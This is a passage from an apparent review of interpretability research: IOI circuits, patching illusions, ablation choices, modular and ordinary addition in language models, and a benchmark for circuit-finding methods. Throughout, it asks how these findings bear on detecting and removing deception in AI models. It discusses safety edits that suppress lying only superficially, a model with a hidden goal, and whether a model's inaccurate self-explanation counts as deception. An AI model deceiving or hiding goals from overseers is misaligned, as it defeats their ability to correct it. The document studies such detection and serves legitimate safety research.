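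### Backup heads, opposing heads and the missing MLPs

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name-mover heads, which write the answer, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. The researchers repeated the search on the damaged model and found the eight backup heads, which contribute little while the name movers are intact. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so makes it more robust to damage, but they did not test this. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares the backup heads with the "hydra effect" that McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023, in which another component compensates when an important head or layer is removed.

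This self-repair complicates a claim such as "we removed the part that causes lying". A developer might ablate the component that normally produces a lie, see the lies continue and wrongly conclude that the component was irrelevant. If the lies stop, other components might still take over under conditions the developer didn't test. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads only because they ran the search again after the ablation. Repeating the search would make sense after any safety edit.

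The two opposing heads, called negative name movers, attend to the right name and then lower its score. Removing both from the circuit raises its logit difference from 3.10 to 4.07. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge, since training heavily penalises confident mistakes. Yao and colleagues found neurons with a similar effect in their agreement circuit. A component that is active whenever a model lies might also be suppressing the lie, in which case removing it would make the lying worse. Ablating the component could show whether it promotes or suppresses the lie, which a probe could not.

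The MLPs are the largest gap in the explanation. Ablating any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but ablating all of them together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. Ablating the first layer's MLP alone had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues left every MLP running when they tested the circuit, so the 87% figure is for 26 heads together with all 12 MLPs. The study explains how information about names moves between positions, but explains much less of how the model processes it there.

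### Effects through a dormant pathway

After the IOI study, researchers tried to locate the position signal more precisely, as a single direction in activation space. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) applied DAS, the search method that scored highest in CausalGym, to the MLP in layer 8, which sits between the S-inhibition and name-mover heads but contributes little to the task. They also applied it to the residual stream, the running total at each position to which every layer adds its output.

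| What the researchers patched | Average fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

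Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, but patching the whole layer, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues use a tiny network to explain how this can happen. It takes a number *x*, computes three hidden values (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which is *x*. The first value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could change the output but is dormant because it is always 0. The input affects the output only through the third.

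If we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5, along the direction halfway between the first and second values, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5, even though the third value, which normally carries the input, is still 1. The patch uses variation in the first value, which does not affect the output, to activate a pathway through the second value that the network does not normally use.

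This effect can easily arise in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small, because at least three quarters of the dimensions of the layer's internal activations don't affect its output. Removing the part of the learned direction that doesn't affect the output reduced the direction's effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. Makelov and colleagues found such directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that the effect depends little on what the layer has learned. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect when the corresponding part was removed. It also closely matched the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, so DAS could find a genuine signal as well as a misleading one.

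In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to calling the effect an illusion. They called the evidence from the MLP weak because patching changed only 4.2% of answers. The measure behind the 46.7% can also exaggerate a patch's effect. If a patch lowers the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25%, and the wrong name has the remaining probability, the logit difference falls by half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure, arguing that several components often share a signal, so a component that supplies half of the shift is important even if it cannot change the answer alone.

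Wu and colleagues also applied the test to the tiny network's third hidden value, which is the genuine carrier. Patching 5 into 1 along it gives 5, but they got only 1.8 after removing the part that doesn't affect the output, so the test would reject the genuine direction. That figure depends on scaling, because the patch gives 5 again if the remaining part is rescaled to length 1, as in the original experiments. But with the same rescaling, the misleading direction also gives 5, since the network has one output, which depends on only one direction. The tiny network therefore shows how the effect arises, but not that the test detects it.

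The disagreement is partly about what counts as an explanation. Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported cases as evidence of hidden causal structure, since the network does respond that way. That standard is reasonable for learning what a patch can make a model do, but a developer who wants to know how the model normally produces a lie needs a stricter one.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing every learned direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place, which requires no training. They prove that when an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. In a small Qwen model reading a film review, one DAS direction just before the output had three times the effect of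 the whole activation on the answer. Across fourteen models, training DAS to match the whole activation's effect, instead of to produce the largest effect, removed most of the excess. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated also had a larger effect than the whole activation, so an excess does not make a direction worthless.

The same reasoning applies to edits that aim to make a model safer. Tanyel and Ayvaz warn that an edit trained to remove a behaviour may suppress it through a mechanism the model does not normally use for it, leaving the usual mechanism in place. A model edited to stop lying, for example, could stop lying in tests but keep the mechanism that produced the lies. Similarly, Makelov and colleagues describe how an edit can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome even if it changes a layer that does not store the tower's location, so a successful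 edit does not show where the fact was stored.

Nobody has yet shown this happening with an edit against deception. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested patching, not ablation or steering, and only on models that had not been trained to be assistants. They show that, under simple assumptions, a direction found by averaging the differences between two sets of examples has no such excess when patched. The warning therefore applies most strongly to directions trained to produce the desired result.

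### How the score depends on the ablation

The 87% figure for the IOI circuit also depends on how the researchers measured it. Miller and colleagues identify six choices in such an experiment, including whether to ablate whole heads or only the connections between them, what to replace the removed activations with, and whether to ablate at every position in the sentence. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same choices.

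They then re-tested the IOI circuit. Its scores fell when they replaced activations with values from a single altered sentence instead of an average, and when they ablated heads at every position. The scores rose when they ablated connections instead of heads. The version that best matched Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit gave a median well above 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage than the full model did. A circuit for ambiguous sentences in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) also exceeds the full model, with a faithfulness of 3.48, where 1 would be a perfect match.

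The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Computing the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by computing the percentages first. They also found wide variation between prompts, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that the wording of the sentences also affects the score when a circuit is derived from one version of the task and scored on another.

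Some of these choices have no correct answer because they define the task. With zero ablation, the circuit must include the components that make the model output a name. Replacing activations with averages preserves that behavior, so the circuit only has to include the components that select which name. Miller and colleagues showed why this matters using two tiny models compiled from known programs. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on these models because the reference circuits assumed zero ablation, while the methods used values from other inputs. When the reference circuits matched the methods' ablation, all three methods recovered them perfectly.

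The faithfulness threshold a researcher chooses can also determine which of two models appears to have the smaller circuit. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared IOI circuits in an ordinary model and one trained to resist adversarial inputs. To reach 70% faithfulness, the ordinary model needed 512 connections and the adversarially trained model needed 1,000. Both needed 1,000 at 85%, but at 95% the ordinary model needed 16,000 and the adversarially trained model needed 2,000. The study requires at least 85% faithfulness to call something a circuit, but even at 85% and above, the results range from a tie to an eightfold difference.

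A developer might report that ablating a component removed 90% of a model's lying. If the ablation replaced the component's activations with their average over prompts that were all likely to elicit lies, that average may still contain the signal to lie. Wang and colleagues avoided a similar mistake by averaging over sentences with three different names, because an average over IOI sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated. The ablation may also have failed on some prompts despite the high overall reduction, and for deception those prompts may matter most.

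### More than one circuit for the same task

Researchers looking for an explanation usually assume that there is one mechanism to find. Chen and colleagues tested this by looking for a set of connections in GPT-2 that could perform IOI with every other connection zeroed out. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of roughly 32,500, and with either set alone the model scored the right name above the wrong one every time. The sets shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the two combined, though this is more than the 46 or so that two random sets of those sizes would share.

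As Chen and colleagues collected 20 such sets, the number of connections shared by all of them kept falling. They found one set of just three connections that did the task, but none of the three was indispensable, because the search still found another good set when any one of them was banned. They distinguish this from self-repair, in which backup heads become important only after damage. They think several mechanisms exist side by side in the undamaged model.

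Their results also cast doubt on the common check of removing a circuit to see whether the rest of the model fails. *Query Circuits* (2025) treats such failures as evidence that a circuit is necessary. When Chen and colleagues removed the first set, accuracy was 46%, about chance for a choice between two names, even though 93% of the second set's connections remained and the complete second set always gave the right answer. The 96 shared connections may be essential, or other connections may interfere with the second set unless they are also switched off. Either way, failure after the removal does not show that the first set was the model's only way to do the task.

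These results call for caution because the search selected connections for succeeding with everything else set to zero, a state that never occurs in normal use. Like DAS, the search might have assembled a mechanism that the full model does not use. Preferring the right name is also an easier standard than matching the model's logit difference. The experiments establish that several sets of connections can do the task, but not that the undamaged model relies on all of them.

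For very small networks, researchers can avoid a biased search by checking every candidate. Méloux and colleagues did this on toy tasks, according to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), and found that several circuits reproduced the same behaviour and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Identifying the right components would therefore not be enough to determine what they compute.

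A similar problem affects methods that replace part of a model with a more readable approximation. The informal note *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) trained such a replacement on a layer that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs. When one input made up 5% of the training data, the replacement learned a special feature for it, although the original layer treats that input like any other. Training penalised the replacement for having many active features, and one memorised feature incurred a smaller penalty than three general ones. The replacement could match the layer's outputs on the training data through a different computation, which might give different results on new inputs. Penalising differences in how the layer and its replacement respond to small changes in the input largely removed the problem in this example.

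If a model has several ways to produce a lie, removing one part may stop the lies in testing even though other parts can also cause lying. Developers could check for this directly by adapting the method that Chen and colleagues used on IOI. After the edit, they would search the model again for any set of connections that can still produce lies, penalising overlap with the part already removed. Finding such a set would show that the model was still capable of lying, but would not prove that it would ever use those connections to do so.

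## Addition and the gap between a known answer and a known mechanism

Arithmetic weakens the second premise of the testbed argument, that researchers who know the right answers can check whether a method has found the real mechanism. A model could output 95 for 36 + 59 by adding the ones and carrying a 1, by recalling the sum from its training data, or by estimating the total and then fixing the last digit. Knowing the answer lets researchers rule out mechanisms that give wrong sums, but it doesn't help them determine which of these three the model used.

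### Adding angles on a circle

The most complete account of how a network does arithmetic comes from a tiny model trained only for that task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add modulo 113. In this kind of addition, the count returns to 0 when it reaches 113, much as 10 + 3 makes 1 on a 12-hour clock.

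The network places each number on several circles. On a circle with frequency *k*, the number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine and combines them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

It then scores each candidate answer *c* as cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

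For example, the last digit of 36 + 59 is 6 + 9 modulo 10. If the ten digits are spaced evenly around a circle, each step is 36°. The digit 6 is at 216°, with cosine −0.81 and sine −0.59, and 9 is at 324°, with cosine 0.81 and sine −0.59. The first identity gives (−0.81)(0.81) − (−0.59)(−0.59), or about −1, and the second gives 0. These are the cosine and sine of 180°, the angle for the digit 5.

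The neighbouring digits 4 and 6 still score cos 36°, or 0.81, so a little noise could produce a wrong answer. A second circle with steps of 108° separates neighbours better but brings digits that differ by 3 close together. Adding the two scores gives 5 a total of 2 and every other digit at most 0.5. With 113 numbers on a single circle, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies.

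The evidence for this account is unusually strong. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, and replacing their activations with the formula's values left accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores clearly hurt performance, while keeping only those frequencies lowered the network's loss, the measure of error used in training, by 70%. By contrast, Wang and colleagues identified which heads mattered for IOI and roughly what they copied, but could not replace most of the mechanism with an equation.

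Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to study how the network learned. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of those right, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. The circular mechanism began to form after about 1,400 passes, while accuracy on unseen pairs was still low. In the agreement study by Yao and colleagues, the mechanism also changed without a matching change in behaviour, although that model performed well throughout.

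Developers could in principle use such a measure to detect a new ability before it appears in tests. But Nanda and colleagues had to find the five frequencies in the finished network before they could look for them earlier in training, and they could not predict when the jump would happen.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They gave the name "Clock" to the procedure described above and reported that some networks used a different one, the "Pizza". A Pizza network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies inside the circle, and the network computes the answer from the midpoint's direction.

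On the circle of ten digits, the midpoint of 6 and 9 lies at 270°, and the midpoint of 2 and 3 lies at 90°. Doubling either angle gives 180°, the position of 5, which is the right last digit for both sums. But 0 and 5 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. The Pizza cannot add this pair on this circle, while the Clock can. The scores for a candidate answer *c* are

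$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad\qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks as *a* and *b* approach opposite sides of the circle.

Zhong and colleagues could therefore test which formula fitted. In a network whose attention stayed the same for every input, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, and the Clock formula about 75%. When they kept only one of this network's circles, accuracy fell to 32.8%, with failures at particular distances between the two numbers. With three circles it was 91.4%, because each circle worked at some of the distances where the others failed.

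Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock, and those with mostly constant attention tended to learn the Pizza. Both got every answer right, so checking their answers could not have distinguished them. Many networks fitted neither description. Only about a third of the one-layer networks, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clean circles. Zhong and colleagues left the others largely unexplained.

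McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that both are versions of one more abstract strategy. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the answer is the one number that all the sets share. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The networks do something similar with approximate sets.

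In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, along with hundreds of new ones. In the supposed Clock network, the inputs to the neurons formed the same filled disc as in the Pizza network, which is what averaging two points would produce. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

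This disagreement is partly about the level of description. Zhong and colleagues relied mainly on the networks' output scores. One of their measures, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.17 for a typical Pizza network and 0.85 for a typical Clock network. Two networks could represent the numbers in the same way midway through and still produce different patterns of output scores. But the two teams also disagree about a factual question, which is what the attention layer passes on. They disagree even though the network is small enough to run on every possible input and the task has no ambiguous cases.

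The choice of mathematical tools can also hide a mechanism. Researchers who had studied modular multiplication found that the network used every frequency, and they suspected a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to their analysis, which used a transform suited to addition. Modulo 11, for instance, every number from 1 to 10 is a power of 2, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Since 8 is 2³ and 5 is 2⁴ (16 − 11), their product matches 2⁷, or 128, which leaves 7 when divided by 11, as does 8 × 5 = 40. Reordering the numbers by exponent showed that the network was again adding on circles.

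### Four accounts of addition in language models

A network trained only on modular addition may not add the way a language model does, which learns arithmetic from text along with everything else. Several teams have studied ordinary addition in general-purpose models, and they describe their findings in very different terms.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that language models neither learn a procedure for arithmetic nor memorise the answers. They tested four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters on short problems such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the final position, where the MLPs in the later half of the model produced the answer. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these later layers were enough to produce the answer.

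Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and others responded to features such as an even first number. Several rules together can give an answer that no single rule could. Suppose that some neurons favour results from 150 to 180, some favour even results, and some favour results that leave 3 when divided by 5. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit all three rules, and a neuron favouring a different range could narrow these to 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics.

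The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one rule. Removing all the neurons for a rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The partial drop could mean that each problem draws on several rules, or that the rules describe the neurons only roughly. The matching was fairly loose, requiring a 60% overlap between the problems that activated a neuron and the problems that a rule covered. The researchers listed the rules by looking for patterns they could recognise, which they acknowledge as a source of bias.

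Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as well as Llama 3.1 8B, and did find an algorithm. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. According to their account, the activations for a number *a* form a helix, with a straight part that grows with the number and circles of several periods *T*:

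$$\text{activation}(a) \approx C\left[\,a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\,\right]^{\top} \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

where the matrix *C* comes from fitting the formula to the model's activations, and each period adds its own cosine and sine. All numbers with the same last digit share a position on the circle of period 10, and all even numbers share one on the circle of period 2.

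To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a number's real activation with the fitted helix. Patching in the real activation raised the right answer's logit by up to 8.34, compared with up to 7.21 for the helix and 6.13 for a standard compression method with the same number of dimensions. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. The helix did worse than the standard compression on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so it leaves out something about how the model represents numbers.

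The models then form a helix for the sum, which Kantamneni and Tegmark take as evidence that the models use the Clock algorithm. This inference is less secure than the evidence for the helix itself, because a Pizza network also arrives at the angle of the sum. Finding the answer on a circle therefore does not show how the model computed it. Kantamneni and Tegmark did locate the stages of the computation in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the final position, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer.

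*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) instead describes the model's work as divided by digit. The researchers looked for neurons sensitive to the units, the tens or the hundreds, and tested each group by patching. In one example, while the model computed 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activations of the units group with those from 261 + 512 = 773. The answer changed to 573, taking only its last digit from the second sum. In Llama 3 8B, patching changed only the intended digit in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates for the 70-billion-parameter version were about half as high. These models read any number up to 999 as a single token, so the input format doesn't force them to treat the digits separately.

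The groups are large, however. On average, about 60% of a layer's MLP neurons belonged to one of them, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. The main experiments also used only sums without carrying, the step that makes one digit depend on another. When Baeumel and colleagues patched in units from a sum that required a carry, the most likely change was to the last digit alone, without an extra 1 in the tens. They infer that the model handles carries elsewhere.

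In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied carrying by giving Qwen3-4B, a model that writes one digit at a time, 10,000 problems with three ten-digit numbers each. Its mistakes were mostly off by one, and they clustered where a small change in the sum of the lower digits would change the carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. Measured in hundreds, that is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is the whole part, 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates this value with some noise and then rounds it down. At the noise level that best fits the data, a value of 1.51 almost never leads to a wrong carry, whereas a value of 1.98 does so about a third of the time. A formula based on this proposal accounts for 80% of the variation in error rates.

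Wen and colleagues base their geometric account mainly on a two-dimensional map of the last layer's activations. The activations form a cluster for each digit, with strands inside it for each possible carry, and most errors lie between clusters. Pushing an activation from one cluster towards the next changed the digit, but in the last layer this would probably happen however the model had worked out the sum. They acknowledge that they have not located the circuit.

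### Rival accounts or different levels

Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but the first team denies that there is a single algorithm and the second names one. Their evidence is easier to reconcile than their conclusions. For example, a neuron that is active when a result is even follows a heuristic, but it could also supply the period-2 part of the helix. Baeumel and colleagues similarly point out that a neuron that favours results from 900 to 999 follows a range rule but also detects a 9 in the hundreds place. In a small exploratory check, they found such rules inside the matching digit groups.

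In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) connected neurons to circles more directly. They identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer 18 MLP of Llama 3.1 8B. Ablating them lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, whereas ablating all the other neurons in that MLP lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model more often gives a number next to the correct one.

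Individually, these neurons resemble heuristics, but together they set the sum's position on each circle. At least in this layer of this model, the bag of heuristics and the helix appear to be one mechanism described at two levels. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) finds the same periods in the same model and reports that fine-tuning makes them more pronounced.

The same experiments show that Llama answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, and only then converting 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues patched activations from month questions into ordinary addition problems, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. Because Llama represents the months in a circle, a researcher could easily but wrongly guess that it moves six steps around that circle. A probe can find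 the circle at the word "August", but the model does not do its adding there. Inferring the mechanism from the circle would be the same error as assuming that BERT's last layer uses phrase boundaries because a probe can read them.

Some differences remain. Qwen3-4B has to produce only the next digit, whereas Llama produces all of 95 in one step, so the two models may be solving different problems. The teams also still disagree about whether the parts form one procedure that covers every sum. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a general addition circuit is a reason to trust a model on sums it has not seen, as long as the circuit keeps controlling the output. A collection of separate rules gives less assurance because it may not cover every sum.

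Nikankin and colleagues found that more heuristic neurons applied to problems the model got wrong than to problems it got right, but that those neurons together gave slightly less support to the right answer. An imprecise Clock could fail in the same way, so these mistakes do not settle whether the models add with heuristics or with the Clock.

### Tracing one sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the computation behind a single answer. The method relies on a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that takes the input to an MLP and uses a few features to predict the output. The one for Haiku had 30 million features across all layers. For each prompt, the researchers then follow these steps:

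1. Run the original model and record where each attention head attends.
2. Run a copy with the transcoder in place of the MLPs and the attention held fixed. Wherever the copy departs from the original, add a correction, so that both give the same output.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes directly to each later feature and to the answer. With attention fixed, these contributions simply add up.
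4. Keep the strongest contributions, group features that do similar jobs, and draw the result as a graph.
5. Suppress or swap features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

For 36 + 59, one path in the graph combines approximate values of the two numbers and leads to features for a sum near 92. Another path starts from the last digits, where a feature for adding a 6 and a 9 leads to features for sums that end in 5. Together, the two paths determine the answer, because 95 is the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. The model doesn't have to carry a 1, because the rough estimate already takes both whole numbers into account.

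This account fits the others fairly well. The last-digit path serves the same function as a circle with period 10, and the rough path serves the same function as the longer periods and the straight part of the helix. Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so outside researchers cannot check the match by applying the other teams' methods to the model.

Arithmetic made the features easy to interpret because Lindsey and colleagues could run the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot where each feature was active. On a grid of the two numbers, a feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 appears as a regular pattern of dots. A researcher who had mislabelled a feature would see the mistake in the plot. A complete and orderly set of problems therefore lets researchers test each proposed part of the mechanism,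 even though knowing the answers does not reveal the mechanism itself.

The team also used this method on a model with a hidden goal, but it has limits. Each graph covers only one prompt, and holding attention fixed leaves out why the heads attended where they did. The corrections in step 2 stand for computation that the features missed. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A transcoder may also match an MLP's output through a different computation, as in Olah's toy example with absolute values. The tests in step 5 are the main safeguard because they use the original model, and replacing the 6 + 9 feature changed that model's answers as predicted.

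### When the model explains its own sum

Haiku described computing the sum by the schoolbook method, with a carried 1. This was partly right, since the model did combine the 6 with the 9. But the description left out the rough estimate and included a carry that doesn't correspond to anything in the graph.

Strategic deception means causing a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome, so a wrong account of one's own processing is not in itself a lie. To show that Haiku was being deceptive, researchers would need evidence that it had information about how it had added and that it gave a different account for a purpose, and they have evidence of neither. If Haiku learned to add and to explain addition separately, as Lindsey and colleagues suggest, its explanation need not match the mechanism. The simplest reading is that the model gave the usual human explanation because it had no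 access to its own mechanism.

The experiment shows that a model's fluent and plausible explanation of its own processing can be wrong, so researchers cannot use such explanations to confirm a proposed mechanism. It does not rule out that models sometimes have access to their own processing. A more direct test would alter the mechanism and check whether the explanation changed with it. If researchers suppressed one of Haiku's two paths, changing how it added, and Haiku still described carrying the 1, that would be good evidence that the explanation did not depend on the mechanism.

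The result also doesn't apply directly to reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Haiku gave its explanation after answering. If a model first writes "carry the 1" and then relies on those words to produce the next digit, the carry is part of how it reached the sum. Researchers would have to check that the model does rely on them, for instance by changing the written carry and seeing whether the answer changes to match.

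These harmless mismatches make it harder to design a deception detector. A monitor that flagged every difference between a model's explanation and its mechanism would flag 36 + 59. Comparing a model's answers with its activations has a similar problem. Wen and colleagues used probes on Qwen's activations to correct some of its wrong digits, which raised its accuracy from 86.3% to 89.6%. When Llama named the wrong month, Feucht and colleagues still recovered the correct sum from its activations in 63% of their interventions. Both models gave wrong answers while their activations held the information needed for the right ones. If a lie were any statement that the model's activations represent as false, some of these errors would count as lies. To distinguish lies from errors, researchers would need evidence that the false answer served some purpose, and studying wrong sums doesn't teach them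 how to find it.

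## Using tasks with known answers to rank methods

The third premise of the testbed argument is that methods which pass on simple tasks deserve more trust, and that researchers can drop methods which fail. The second half is easier to defend than the first. Suppose that 95% of the methods that would work on deception pass an easy test, and that 60% of the methods that would not work also pass it. The figures are invented, but they show the pattern. For a researcher who starts with even odds, the two outcomes give

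$$P(\text{works} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.60} \approx 0.61 \qquad\qquad P(\text{works} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.40} \approx 0.11$$

Passing a task with a known answer raises the estimate of a method's quality only a little, because many poor methods pass too. Failing lowers the estimate a lot, provided that good methods nearly always pass. If only 60% of good methods passed, the same share as poor methods, a failure would not change the estimate.

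### Scoring a search for circuits

Mueller and colleagues included IOI and arithmetic in their benchmark, MIB, because other teams had studied both tasks extensively. They added ARC, a set of school science questions, and multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects. One track of the benchmark tests how well methods find circuits, and the other tests how well they find a single variable inside a model.

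In the circuit track, a method rates the importance of every connection in the model. The researchers keep the top-rated connections to form circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and measure the faithfulness *f* of each. Two scores summarise the results:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

where *C<sub>k</sub>* is the circuit that contains a proportion *k* of the connections. CPR is higher for circuits that do the task well, and CMD is lower for circuits that behave like the full model. The two can conflict. GPT-2 small has heads that lower the score of the right name in IOI, so leaving them out improves CPR but can worsen CMD. CMD is the better guide for a researcher who wants to explain everything the model does, including what it does badly.

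If a method's circuits recovered nothing at any size up to half of the connections, its CMD would be about 0.75, and random circuits score between 0.68 and 0.75. A weakness of CMD is that circuits with less than 5% of the connections contribute only a twentieth of the score, so a method could score 0.03 even if its circuits recovered nothing until they had more than 2% of the connections. Researchers who want a circuit small enough to read would need to examine the small sizes separately.

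The most direct method is to patch each connection in turn and measure the effect, but this takes a separate run of the model for every connection. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the slope of the output:

$$\text{effect of } v \approx (v' - v)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where *v* is an activation on the original input, *v′* is its value on the altered input, and *m* is the logit difference. The estimate is poor where the output does not respond in a straight line, so a refined version averages the slope at several points between the two inputs. Mask optimisation works differently. It gives every connection a dial between "keep" and "ablate" and trains all the dials together, so that the model behaves as before with as few connections as possible.

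The table gives some of the results. For the small model that Mueller and colleagues built around a known IOI circuit, the first column of figures shows how often a method rates a connection inside that circuit above one outside it. Chance would give 0.5. The other columns give Llama 3.1 8B's CMD, which is better when lower.

| Method | Known circuit | IOI | Arithmetic | Science, easy | Science, hard |
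|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Same, slopes averaged between inputs | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Same, slopes averaged between activations | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Random ratings | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Attribution methods located circuits best overall. Mask optimisation needed too much memory for Llama but was competitive on the smaller models, scoring 0.03 on IOI in both GPT-2 small and Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Information flow routes keep a connection when the sender's output resembles the receiver's input. They don't intervene on the model, and they usually did much worse.

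IOI and arithmetic were enough to expose that weakness, but the three attribution methods scored within 0.01 of each other on these tasks. Their scores differed more on the science questions. The method that best recovered the known circuit did worst of the three on the hard questions, with a score twice that of plain attribution patching. A researcher who chose among these methods using only the known circuit would have picked the wrong one for that task.

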